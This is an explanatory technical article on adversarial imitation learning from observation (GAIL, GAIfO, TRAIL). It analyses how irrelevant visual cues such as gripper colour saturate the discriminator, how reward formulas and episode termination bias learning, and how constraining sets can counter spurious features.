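# How superficial visual cues can stall adversarial imitation from observation

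## How a classifier becomes a reward in imitation from observation

In imitation from observation, an agent must learn a task from recordings of an expert. The recordings contain images or measurements such as joint angles, but not the commands that the expert issued. Adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the expert's recordings from the agent's, and reward the agent for behaviour that the classifier scores as likely to be the expert's. These methods have worked well in simulation, but they can fail when the two sets of recordings differ in something visible but irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a robot's gripper. The classifier can then separate the recordings by that difference alone, and the reward may carry no information about how to do the task.

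A robot arm has to lift a red block off a table while a camera films it. The arm's *policy*, usually a neural network in current work, is the rule that turns its observations into the next motor command. In *reinforcement learning*, the arm tries things out, receives a number called the *reward* after each step, and changes its policy to increase the total reward over an attempt. Someone has to write that reward. For the block, it could be the height above the table, if a sensor measures it. For many other tasks, a good formula is hard to write, but it is easy to record someone competent doing the task. Imitation learning uses these recordings, called *demonstrations*, instead of a hand-written reward.

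When a demonstration includes the expert's commands, the agent can learn to predict them from the observations (behavioural cloning), though its small errors tend to compound over an attempt. Often the demonstration doesn't include them. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, give online video as the main case, since a clip of a person handling an object doesn't record the muscle commands. In other cases the commands exist but don't suit the learner's body. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, point out that copying actions assumes that expert and learner have the same actions available and that these have the same results for both, which is false even when a slow robot learns from a fast one. Without usable commands, the agent can compare only the effects of behaviour, such as where the gripper went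 and whether the block left the table.

### From GAIL to GAIfO

The adversarial idea came to imitation learning from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other, one to produce images and one to estimate the probability that an image came from the real data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the image generator with a policy. Their method, GAIL, runs the policy, trains a classifier (the *discriminator*) to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and uses the discriminator's output to compute the reward for a step of reinforcement learning. On simulated walking and running tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, but it needed about as many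 trials as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

GAIL's discriminator compares state-action pairs (s, a), so it requires the expert's actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) removes this requirement. Its method, GAIfO, dates from 2018 and replaces each pair with a state transition (s, s′), the states before and after a step.

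The classifier needs two states rather than one because a single state may not show which way the agent is moving. In their survey, Torabi and colleagues give the example of two agents that run around a ring at the same speed in opposite directions. They visit the same states equally often but do opposite things. Similarly, an arm that lifts the red block and an arm that sets it down can produce the same still images, and only the order of the frames distinguishes them.

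To state the goal exactly, Torabi and colleagues define the state-transition occupancy of a policy π:

ρ_π(s, s′) = Σ_a P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that gives early moments more weight than late ones. Multiplying the occupancy by 1 − γ makes it a probability distribution over transitions. Summing over a removes the actions, so two policies that issue different commands but produce the same transitions have the same occupancy, and matching occupancies cannot distinguish them. This cannot happen in GAIL, because each state-action occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. Torabi and colleagues accept the ambiguity because they want the imitator to reproduce the expert's effect on the world.

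The agent and the discriminator then play a game over one quantity:

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, s′)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

E is an average, over the expert's transitions in the left-hand term and over the agent's in the right-hand term. D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a transition came from the expert. Training the discriminator pushes the quantity up by moving D toward 1 for the expert's transitions and toward 0 for the agent's. The policy is trained to lower the same quantity, and since it affects only the right-hand term, it can do this only by producing transitions with a high D.

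From here on, D(s) is the probability that observation s came from the expert, where s may be a single image, a transition or a short stack of frames. Papers differ on this convention. Ho and Ermon, and later Torabi and colleagues, use D for the probability that the data came from the *imitator*, so their log D is log(1 − D) in the notation used here, and GAIfO's reward is −log(1 − D). (The GAIfO paper's diagram of its image version uses the opposite convention from its text, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.)

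In each round of training on the block task, the arm runs its current policy for several attempts and stores the transitions. The discriminator then takes gradient steps on these and the expert's transitions, using binary cross-entropy loss. Each of the arm's new transitions receives the reward −log(1 − D), and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy. Torabi and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a policy may move in one update. The updated policy then produces new transitions for the discriminator to learn from in the next round.

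The policy learns differently from an image generator. The generator learns by backpropagation through the discriminator, which gives a direction of change for every pixel. The policy gets only a score for what the arm did, so it has to find better commands by trying different ones and comparing their scores.

### What the ideal discriminator computes

Suppose that the policy stands still for a while and the discriminator becomes as good as any classifier could be. Let p_E(s) and p_agent(s) be the probabilities of observation s in the expert's and the agent's recordings. For each s separately, the discriminator has to maximise

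p_E(s) log D(s) + p_agent(s) log(1 − D(s))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p_E/D = p_agent/(1 − D), and therefore

D*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_agent(s))

This is Goodfellow and colleagues' result, with expert recordings in place of real images. If a view of the gripper closing on the block is three times as common in the expert's recordings as in the agent's, its ideal score is 3/4. A view that only the agent produces has an ideal score of 0.

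Putting D* back into the objective shows what the agent is minimising. Write m for the even mixture (p_E + p_agent)/2, and KL(p ‖ q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. The objective becomes

−log 4 + KL(p_E ‖ m) + KL(p_agent ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_E, p_agent)

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is half the sum of the two KL terms. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when their *supports* do not overlap, that is, when no observation has non-zero probability under both. Ho and Ermon leave out the factor of one half, so the maximum of their version is twice as large.

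Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that this game ends with the two distributions equal. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that the update acts on the agent's distribution directly. A robot arm can change its distribution only indirectly, by moving differently. When the observations are camera images, a divergence of zero would require the agent's images to match the expert's in every respect, including those that no motor command can alter.

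### Three ways to turn the score into a reward

GAIfO's reward formula is one of three in common use. All three are functions of the discriminator's *logit*, ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p_E/p_agent) for the ideal discriminator.

| Reward | In terms of ℓ | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| log D | −log(1 + e^−ℓ) | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
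| log D − log(1 − D) | ℓ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |

GAIL and GAIfO use −log(1 − D), which follows directly from the min-max objective. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested substituting log D when training image generators, because the original term goes flat early in training. With the ideal discriminator, the logit's average over the agent's observations is −KL(p_agent ‖ p_E), so an agent that maximises it minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Burnwal and colleagues present this derivation as GAIL's, although Ho and Ermon's original GAIL objective is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

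The logit reward is usually called AIRL, after *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). The discriminator in that paper has the form e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where f is a learned function of state and action. This form requires the action, which a video does not include, so methods that learn from observation tend to use only the logit. *TAD* (2026), for example, applies the logit to an ordinary discriminator whose inputs are joint positions from single frames, so it lacks the information about direction that transitions contain.

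The sign of the reward affects how long the agent keeps an attempt going. Because −log(1 − D) is always positive, each extra step adds reward and encourages the agent to continue, whereas log D is always negative and encourages it to stop. If an attempt at the block task ends once the block is lifted, a positive reward can favour an arm that hovers just short of lifting it. A negative reward can favour an arm that knocks the block off the table, if that also ends the attempt. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents on ten control tasks. In tasks where a fall or a dropped object ends the attempt early, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards, which they attributed largely to the bias towards long attempts rather than to actual imitation. The advantage disappeared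 when they added an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that follows the end of an attempt and removes the incentive to stop early or late.

With that correction, the logit did best on demonstrations from trained agents, and −log(1 − D) did best on demonstrations from people. No formula is best in every setting. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared the rewards again and found that the logit did slightly better than GAIL's reward on simulated locomotion but poorly on small arcade games, where its mostly negative rewards probably taught the agents to end the game. They then had a language model propose new reward functions. The best was an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that is almost flat below ℓ = −1.8. They attribute part of its success to this flat stretch, which filters out near-random behaviour.

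On the arcade games in those experiments, most of the log ratios fell between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2. A log ratio of −2 corresponds to D of about 0.12, so the discriminator was seldom highly confident. Rankings of reward formulas from such tasks are therefore weak evidence of how the formulas would compare when the discriminator scores nearly all of the agent's observations at 0.001. A reward that is flat for log ratios below −1.8 would not help an agent whose observations all fall in that range.

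### From joint angles to images

Torabi and colleagues first tested GAIfO on low-dimensional states, in simulated tasks such as balancing a double pendulum, hopping and walking. It performed about as well as GAIL, which had the expert's actions, and beat the other methods for imitation from observation on most tasks. In the large study by Orsini and colleagues, discriminators that received only states did almost as well as those that also received actions, and on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, leaving the actions out worked better. Missing actions are therefore not the main difficulty, at least when the states are clean measurements.

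A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so GAIfO's image version gives the policy a stack of four greyscale frames, from time t − 3 to t, and the discriminator a stack of three, from t − 1 to t + 1. Convolutional networks process both stacks. Greyscale removes hue but keeps brightness, so a dark gripper would still stand out from a light one.

For the visual experiments, Torabi and colleagues used TRPO to train experts on low-level state features in tasks simulated in PyBullet, then filmed the trained policies. The imitators had only these videos. The researchers compared GAIfO with behavioral cloning from observation (BCO), which learns to infer the missing actions and then copies them, and time-contrastive networks (TCN), which reward the agent for staying close at each moment to a learned encoding of the demonstration. They left out GAIL because its discriminator would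 have needed a redesign to combine actions with pixels. Averaged over ten trials, GAIfO's scores were much higher than those of BCO and TCN but lower than the expert's, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

In the most informative comparison, GAIfO matched an agent that learned from the same kind of images by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the true reward. The discriminator's reward therefore worked about as well as the true one in these tasks. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap to the expert comes from information missing from the images.

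The test conditions favoured the method, though. The experts were policies trained in the same PyBullet tasks, and the paper describes no change of body, colour or camera between the experts' videos and the imitators'. If both came from the same renderer, as this implies, then movement was almost the only thing the discriminator could use to tell them apart. So the result shows that a discriminator can extract a usable reward from pixels when there are no superficial visual differences to exploit. The online videos that motivated the method are full of such differences, such as a person's hand where the robot has a metal gripper, so the result may not carry over to them.

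### Where the method stands now

GAIfO is still a common starting point. In their survey, Burnwal and colleagues place it among the methods that match the agent's distribution of states or transitions to the expert's, and much of what they list in that group modifies one of its parts. GAIfO learns only from the latest attempts and discards older ones, so some researchers have adapted it to reuse them. Its discriminators are often unstable and need careful tuning. One variant replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, and another replaces the Jensen-Shannon loss with a Wasserstein loss. Burnwal and colleagues also criticize reducing a whole image to a single score, because this discards most of what the image contains. Later variants score patches of the image separately or compress the frames before the discriminator receives them. The survey lists learning from video shot from another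 viewpoint, such as YouTube clips, as an open problem, since many existing methods can handle only small changes of camera angle.

In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a gripper to reach for an object and pick it up, using 30 human demonstrations without action labels. Some demonstrations were deliberately too fast or too steeply pitched for the robot. Plain GAIfO, with the reward −log(1 − D), succeeded in 35–42% of simulated trials, depending on where the object lay, and in only 10–20% of trials on the real robot, with ten trials per setting. Reducing the weight of expert transitions unlike anything the robot had yet done raised success to 84–88% in simulation and to 70 or 80% on the real robot.

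The policy observed positions, angles and velocities, and the experiment used no camera images. The learning algorithm was otherwise the same. According to the researchers, plain GAIfO was held back by motions in the expert's recordings that the robot's body could not reproduce.

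## How a visual cue can stop the agent from learning

Unlike the colour of a gripper, the motions that held back plain GAIfO in that experiment were at least part of how the expert did the task.

Suppose the expert's videos of the block task show a light gripper, but the arm that has to learn has a dark one. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) made this kind of change to a simulated lifting task, and their baseline agent got worse at lifting. The change mimicked the scratches and wear that alter a real robot after the demonstrations are recorded. The gripper's colour is a *visual cue*, a visible difference between expert and agent recordings that has no bearing on success. The height of the block is a *task-relevant feature* because it shows progress.

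### From one reliable difference to a stall

An untrained arm waves about and seldom touches the block. Its recordings differ from the expert's in two ways: the gripper is dark, and the block stays on the table. The discriminator's loss measures only how well it separates the recordings, so it can use either difference to lower the loss. But the colour difference appears in every frame, while the block is in the air only towards the end of each expert attempt, and a discriminator trained by gradient descent tends to learn the more frequent feature first.

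On a frame from the agent, the discriminator's loss is −log(1 − D), and its derivative with respect to the logit is D. On an expert frame the derivative is D − 1, which also shrinks towards zero as D approaches 1. An undecided discriminator, with D = 0.5, gets a correction of 0.5 from each agent frame. Once it has learned to use the colour and D has fallen to 0.001, the correction is 0.001, or 500 times smaller. This factor multiplies the gradient of every weight, including those that could have learned to respond to the height of the block, so the discriminator still makes progress on the block, but very slowly.

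Now the arm happens to lift the block for a moment. To learn from this, the agent needs a higher reward for that attempt than for the others. But the gripper is still dark, so D and the reward −log(1 − D) are both still about 0.001. A method such as TRPO makes an action more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, which is how much the rewards that followed it exceeded what the agent usually gets from that point on. If every frame gets the same reward and all attempts last equally long, every advantage is zero apart from estimation error, so the update has no reason to favor any action.

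The discriminator is then in *saturation*, meaning it separates expert and agent almost perfectly and gives nearly all of the agent's observations the same extreme score. The agent *stalls* if it stops improving while its policy still performs well below the expert's. Saturation usually leads to a stall, but an agent with another source of information can keep improving. Żołna and colleagues gave agents a fixed reward of 0 for their own frames and 1 for the expert's, and these agents still learned to lift a block about half as well as the best ones. Their replay memory also held the expert's transitions, including the actions, which an agent that learns from video alone does not have.

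When the discriminator saturates, its objective approaches 0, the highest value it can have, although the arm has come no closer to passing for the expert. Training is supposed to end instead with agent observations that match the expert's, D = 0.5 everywhere and an objective of −log 4, or about −1.39. The reward is constant in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from a flat reward curve whether the agent has finished learning or never started. The discriminator's accuracy distinguishes them, since it is about 50% if the agent has finished and close to 100% if it never started. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) argues that GAIL's discriminator is not a valid reward function even when training succeeds, because the reward is then constant.

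Learning can also stall later in training. According to Żołna and colleagues, the discriminator may at first use both task-relevant features and the cue. As the arm gets better at lifting, the height of the block becomes less useful for telling the recordings apart, while the colour remains as useful as before. Further training therefore shifts the discriminator towards the colour. The reward becomes less informative just as the arm begins to succeed, and the arm's performance can fall again. Żołna and colleagues expect the problem to be more severe in motor control than in image generation, because an image generator can change the colour of its pixels but an arm can't change the colour of its gripper.

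The discriminator can saturate even without a superficial visual cue. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note that early in training a learner often visits states that the expert never visited, and that this alone can saturate the discriminator. For example, an arm that moves erratically at the far end of the table is easy to recognise whatever the colour of its gripper. This difference in behaviour shrinks if the arm starts to move more like the expert, whereas a difference in colour remains however the arm moves.

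### What can serve as a cue

The agent can't control the colour of the gripper, the lighting or the position of the camera, so no policy can reduce a difference in these between its own videos and the demonstrations. Recording more demonstrations under the same conditions doesn't help either, because the new videos will show the same light-coloured gripper.

Small demonstration sets produce cues by accident. Suppose the expert and the agent use the same gripper, lamp and camera, and the block starts each attempt at a random place. Over infinitely many attempts, the expert's and agent's starting positions would have the same distribution. But with only 100 demonstrations, the discriminator can memorise 100 starting positions and classify every other one as the agent's. The baseline discriminators of Żołna and colleagues did this when the scene contained two extra blocks. More generally, *Non-parametric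 estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) attributes discriminators that are constant on each of the two sets to training on finite samples instead of the true distributions. More demonstrations help, and a demonstration kept out of training exposes the problem, because a discriminator that has memorised starting positions will score it as the agent's. The same check would miss a difference in gripper colour, since the held-out demonstration shows the same light gripper as the others.

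Some cues lie in the movement itself, such as the speed of the arm or a slight tremor in the expert's hand. The agent could change these, but they don't matter for the task. According to *PDM* (2026), a study of legged robots that imitate recorded motion, artifacts from transferring a recorded motion to a robot with different proportions can worsen early saturation, as can random variation of the simulator's physics during training. A cue of this kind does give the reward a direction, since an arm that moves too fast can earn more by slowing down, but that direction has little to do with lifting the block. However, once the arm matches the expert's speed, the discriminator can no longer use speed and has to rely on something else, so a cue in the movement can disappear during training.

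In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player steers a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second. The agent could command up to 1.0, and it used exactly that limit on 99.65% of steps. It played badly, drifting passively towards the centre of the board. The researchers then varied only the distance between peg and ball and recorded the discriminator's logit. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, as a reward should, but only from 0.09 to 0.00, so the discriminator's output D fell from 0.52 to 0.50.

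Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have separated expert and agent by the size of the commands alone, but they do not claim that the narrow range of logits caused the poor play. Their other figures fit this explanation only partly. A clean split by command size should have produced an accuracy near 100%, but the discriminator's was 55–60%, although the researchers froze it whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples passed 75%. The observations were also positions and velocities rather than images. Still, the case shows that a reward can be nearly flat around D = 0.5 as well as around D = 0, so an agent may fail to learn even when the discriminator is not saturated. In *TAD*, too, the success rate stayed near its starting level after a combination of changes reduced saturation.

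### An ideal discriminator would still rank the arm's frames

A visual cue can leave the information about the task intact. In the block task, for example, a good state with the gripper closed around the block might be four times as common in the expert's recordings as in the agent's, which gives it odds of 4:1 for the expert and an ideal score of D = 0.8. A bad state with the gripper far away might have odds of 1:4 and an ideal score of D = 0.2.

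Now add a dark gripper that is 1,000 times rarer in the expert's recordings than in the agent's. If the colour is independent of the state in both sets of recordings, the probabilities multiply, and so do the odds:

p_E(state, colour) / p_agent(state, colour) = [p_E(state) / p_agent(state)] · [p_E(colour) / p_agent(colour)]

The good state now has odds of 0.004 and the bad state 0.00025. Both scores are close to zero, but the good state's odds are still 16 times the bad state's. The reward formula determines whether the arm can learn from this difference.

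| Reward | Gap without the cue | Good state with the cue | Bad state with the cue | Gap with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.386 | 0.00399 | 0.00025 | 0.0037 |
| log D | 1.386 | −5.53 | −8.29 | 2.77 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 2.77 | −5.52 | −8.29 | 2.77 |

GAIfO's reward, −log(1 − D), equals the logarithm of 1 plus the odds. When the odds are tiny, this is almost the same as the odds themselves, so the cue shrinks the gap about 370-fold. If the reward is instead the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, the cue subtracts log 1000, or 6.9, from the reward of every frame and leaves the gap unchanged. If the reward is log D, the gap grows, because log D is steep near D = 0 and flattens out near D = 1.

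An agent can still learn from a gap of 0.0037. Many reinforcement learning programs rescale the advantages before each update, which cancels out a uniform reduction. The small gap becomes a problem when other influences on the update haven't shrunk with it, such as errors in the agent's estimates of future reward, or the fixed bonus for varied behaviour that some versions of GAIL add. *PDM* describes the same problem in a discriminator that becomes too strong, which makes the rewards so small that noise can obscure them.

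The logit reward is safe only if the cue is equally strong in every frame. If the arm can move its gripper behind the block, where the camera doesn't see it, the colour no longer lowers the logit in those frames, and the logit rises by 6.9. This is about two and a half times the difference between a good state and a bad one, which is 2.77. The arm could then earn more reward by hiding its gripper than by grasping the block.

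### Cues that leave no overlap

The factor of 1/1000 depended on a few expert frames showing a dark gripper. If none do, the factor is 0. Every agent frame then has p_E(s) = 0, so D*(s) = 0, whether the block is on the table or in the air. The reward −log(1 − D) is 0 for every agent frame, and the logit is minus infinity. Because D* is the same for all these frames, no reward formula based on it can rank lifting the block above leaving it on the table.

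The same thing shows up in the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The mixture m gives each expert observation half its probability under the expert's distribution, because the agent never produces that observation. So log(p_E/m) is log 2 for every expert observation, and by the same argument log(p_agent/m) is log 2 for every agent observation. Both KL terms equal log 2, and so does their average. This holds for every policy the arm could adopt, so by this measure an arm that lifts the block perfectly is as far from the expert as one that never moves.

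In theory, almost any difference in colour is enough to stop the agent from learning. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, but images of the block task depend on little more than a few joint angles and the position of the block, so they fill only a thin, curved sheet (a low-dimensional manifold) in the space of all possible images. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that if two distributions lie on two such sheets, and the sheets do not line up exactly, then a perfect discriminator exists, its output is constant around almost every point of both sheets, and the divergence between the distributions is log 2 however close together the sheets lie. A change of shade too slight for a person to notice would be enough to shift the arm's sheet away from the expert's.

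This also helps explain why GAIfO worked on images. The same renderer probably produced both sets of videos. If so, they lay on a single sheet, where the theorem doesn't apply and the two distributions could overlap. Real cameras add random noise to every pixel, which spreads the images around the sheet and restores some overlap. But when the noise is weak and the colour difference is large, the overlap is far too small to matter in training.

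Arjovsky and Bottou also tested how quickly a real network finds such a separation. They trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-pass generator, which already produced good images. The generator's gradient from the original loss fell by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

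The theorem about vanishing gradients does not apply directly to imitation, because the policy learns from rewards and not from a gradient through the discriminator. The result about constant scores still applies, because if all of the agent's frames get the same score, the policy can't learn which attempts were better. Because of this weakness in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, some researchers replace it with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the observations are.

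### Why a trained network may do worse than the ideal

When a cue overlaps between the expert's frames and the agent's, the ideal discriminator still ranks good states above bad ones. A trained network learns this ranking only if doing so reduces its loss enough, and in the odds example the reduction is almost zero. Suppose the expert spends 80% of its frames in good states and the agent 20%, and the dark gripper appears in all of the agent's frames but only one in a thousand of the expert's. Learning to distinguish good states from bad ones would raise the discriminator's objective by 0.39 without the cue, but by only 0.0008 once the network has learned the colour.

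Researchers who study classifiers call this *gradient starvation*. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in the training images, then trained an ordinary deep network. The network correctly classified 100% of new images with the same brightness changes, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. It had learned nothing useful about whiskers and ears, although these were visible in every training photograph.

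They also derived a bound for a network with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Applied to the block task, the bound covers a case where a light gripper appears in every expert frame, a lifted block appears in a tenth of them, and neither appears in any agent frame. When the network is 99.99% confident that a frame showing only the light gripper comes from the expert, it is at most 72% confident about a frame showing only a lifted block. In logits, the gripper contributes 9.2 and the block at most 0.92, although a lifted block would be conclusive evidence by itself.

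*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory and gives an even simpler demonstration, in which a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not get it to use the vertical one. The paper also proves that, for two coupled features in a simplified network, strengthening the dominant feature reduces what the network finally learns about the weaker one.

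All three results concern classifiers with fixed training data and no agent. A discriminator receives new agent frames in every round, which could help it learn features it had neglected. But the gripper is dark in every one of those frames, so the new data reinforce the cue each time. The evidence that a network can miss task-relevant features is therefore strong, but showing that such a network can stall an agent requires experiments with agents.

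Starvation also removes much of the advantage of the logit reward. That reward preserves differences between tiny scores, but the loss puts almost no pressure on the network to make those differences accurate. Scores of 0.00001 and 0.000001 on two agent frames differ by less than 0.00001 in loss but by 2.3 in logit, almost as much as the good and the bad state in the example. If a reflection on the table causes that difference, the arm receives a strong reward for the reflection. Arjovsky and Bottou found a related trade-off in image generators. Replacing the original loss with −log D stopped the gradients from vanishing, but the gradients became larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse.

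### When attempts can end early

So far, we have assumed that all attempts last equally long. If they can end early, even a constant reward affects what the agent does. A positive reward favours long attempts (survival bias), and a negative one favours short attempts (termination bias). Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced this bias to the reward of zero that the agent implicitly receives after an attempt ends.

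The bias can outweigh a discriminator that works properly. In an example from the same paper, an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An imitator moves to the second state, returns to the first, and goes to the second again before reaching the goal. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0 for the step back, D = 1/2 for each step forward from the first state to the second, and D = 2/3 for the final step. The reward −log(1 − D) for these steps is 0, 0.69 and 1.10, respectively. With a discount factor of 0.99, the imitator's detour has a total discounted reward of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

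Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent can learn from a reward that carries no information. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for everything and trained a simulated one-legged hopper, whose attempt ends when it falls. Just by staying upright, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, which was more than behavioural cloning achieved. An agent with a saturated discriminator could improve in the same way on a walking task, so partial progress there is poor evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

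Negative rewards cause the opposite problem, and a visual cue makes it worse. In the odds example without the cue, 200 steps in good states earn a total logit reward of about +277, while ten bad steps that end with the block knocked off the table earn −14. The cue subtracts 6.9 from every step, which changes the totals to about −1,104 and −83, so the arm now does best by knocking the block off the table. With the logit reward, the cue preserves the ranking of states but can reverse the ranking of attempts that differ in length. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that this reward tends to be negative early in training even without such a cue, because an untrained policy is easy to tell from the expert.

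One proposed remedy is an absorbing state whose reward comes from the discriminator. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a single absorbing state does not distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one.

A visual cue would add a second problem. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the absorbing state by a marker set to 1 and zeros everywhere else, so it contains no gripper and looks the same for expert and agent. If both reach it about equally often, its ideal score is close to 0.5, which gives a reward near 0 under the logit formula and near 0.69 under −log(1 − D). The arm's ordinary frames earn at most −5.5 and 0.004 respectively. Under either formula, the arm would do best to end the attempt at once and stay in the only state where its colour does not lower its reward. Kostrikov and colleagues had no reason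 to test this, because their agents observed positions and joint measurements rather than images.

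## The view that the discriminator uses the wrong features

If the discriminator can separate the recordings by the gripper's colour while ignoring the block, one remedy is to stop it from using the colour. Żołna and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, based task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL) on this idea and presented the final version in November 2020. TRAIL keeps GAIL's adversarial game and its reward. According to them, GAIL fails because discriminators learn "spurious associations between visual features and expert labels", a problem that gets worse as the arm improves.

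"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" calls a feature task-irrelevant if it does not affect the unknown reward that the expert's policy maximizes. When the task is to lift a red block, for example, the positions of the other blocks are irrelevant. Because the reward is unknown, recordings alone don't show which features are irrelevant. Someone has to supply that knowledge, and the paper's method, TRAIL, is one way to do so.

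### Causal confusion in policies and in discriminators

This kind of mistake is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) studied it in policies that learn to predict an expert's actions. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the learner in this setting has all the inputs the expert had but is not told which of them caused the expert's actions. In the best-known example, a driving policy receives the car's speed as an input and learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

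A discriminator predicts the label "expert" instead of an action. A light-colored gripper appears in every frame with that label, but it doesn't cause the expert's attempts to succeed. More data of the same kind may not help. The survey describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's pairwise preferences suffered from causal confusion even with many comparisons.

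Some researchers deny that the policy's failure is causal and instead blame covariate shift, in which the policy's own errors take it to situations unlike its training data. That explanation fits a discriminator less well, because each round of its training includes the agent's latest frames, which are the ones it has to score. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that, whatever its name, the problem is "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Consulting the expert during training is a general but burdensome remedy. Otherwise, each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

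### Constraining sets and the reversed loss

TRAIL requires two extra sets of frames, one from the expert and one from the agent, that differ from each other only in irrelevant ways. On these *constraining sets*, the discriminator must do no better than chance:

½ · P(D(s) ≥ ½ | s from the expert's set) + ½ · P(D(s) < ½ | s from the agent's set) ≤ ½

The left-hand side is the discriminator's accuracy, averaged over the two sets.

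The simplest choice is the first 10 frames of every attempt. In the experiments, these cover one second for the simulated Sawyer arm, which receives 10 commands a second, and half a second for the smaller simulated Jaco arm, which receives 20. In that time the arm has hardly moved and the block is still on the table. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the agent's, it must be using something like the gripper, the lighting or the arrangement of the objects. The second choice is to use frames from a random policy run on both the expert's robot and the agent's. These show the arm in more positions, but collecting them requires access to the expert's setup, which may no longer exist.

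In training, the discriminator maximises the usual objective minus a second copy of it, computed on the constraining sets:

Σ [log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A))] − λ · 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · Σ [log D(ŝ_E) + log(1 − D(ŝ_A))]

Here s_E and s_A are ordinary frames from the expert and the agent, and ŝ_E and ŝ_A come from the constraining sets. The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] is 1 while the discriminator's accuracy on the constraining frames is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. The minus sign reverses the training on the constraining frames, pushing the discriminator towards the wrong answer until its accuracy on them falls below one half.

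A discriminator with two features shows why this makes the discriminator ignore the gripper's colour but still use the block. Its logit is w times the gripper's shade (+1 for light, −1 for dark) plus v times the block's height. The ordinary part of the objective raises w in proportion to the discriminator's average error, which is 1 − D on an expert frame and D on an agent frame. The reversed part lowers w in proportion to the error on the early frames. While v is 0, these errors are equal and the two effects cancel. Once the discriminator starts to use height, its error shrinks on expert frames where the block is in the air, but not on early frames, where the block is always on the table. The reversed part is then stronger, so w falls. If w drops below zero, the discriminator gets the early frames wrong, and the reversed part switches off. Without this switch, w could keep falling, and the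 discriminator would use the shade again with the opposite sign.

The constraint applies only to the early frames, so the method depends on the network treating colour the same way later in the attempt. A real network may be flexible enough to ignore the gripper's colour while the arm is in its starting pose and use it from then on.

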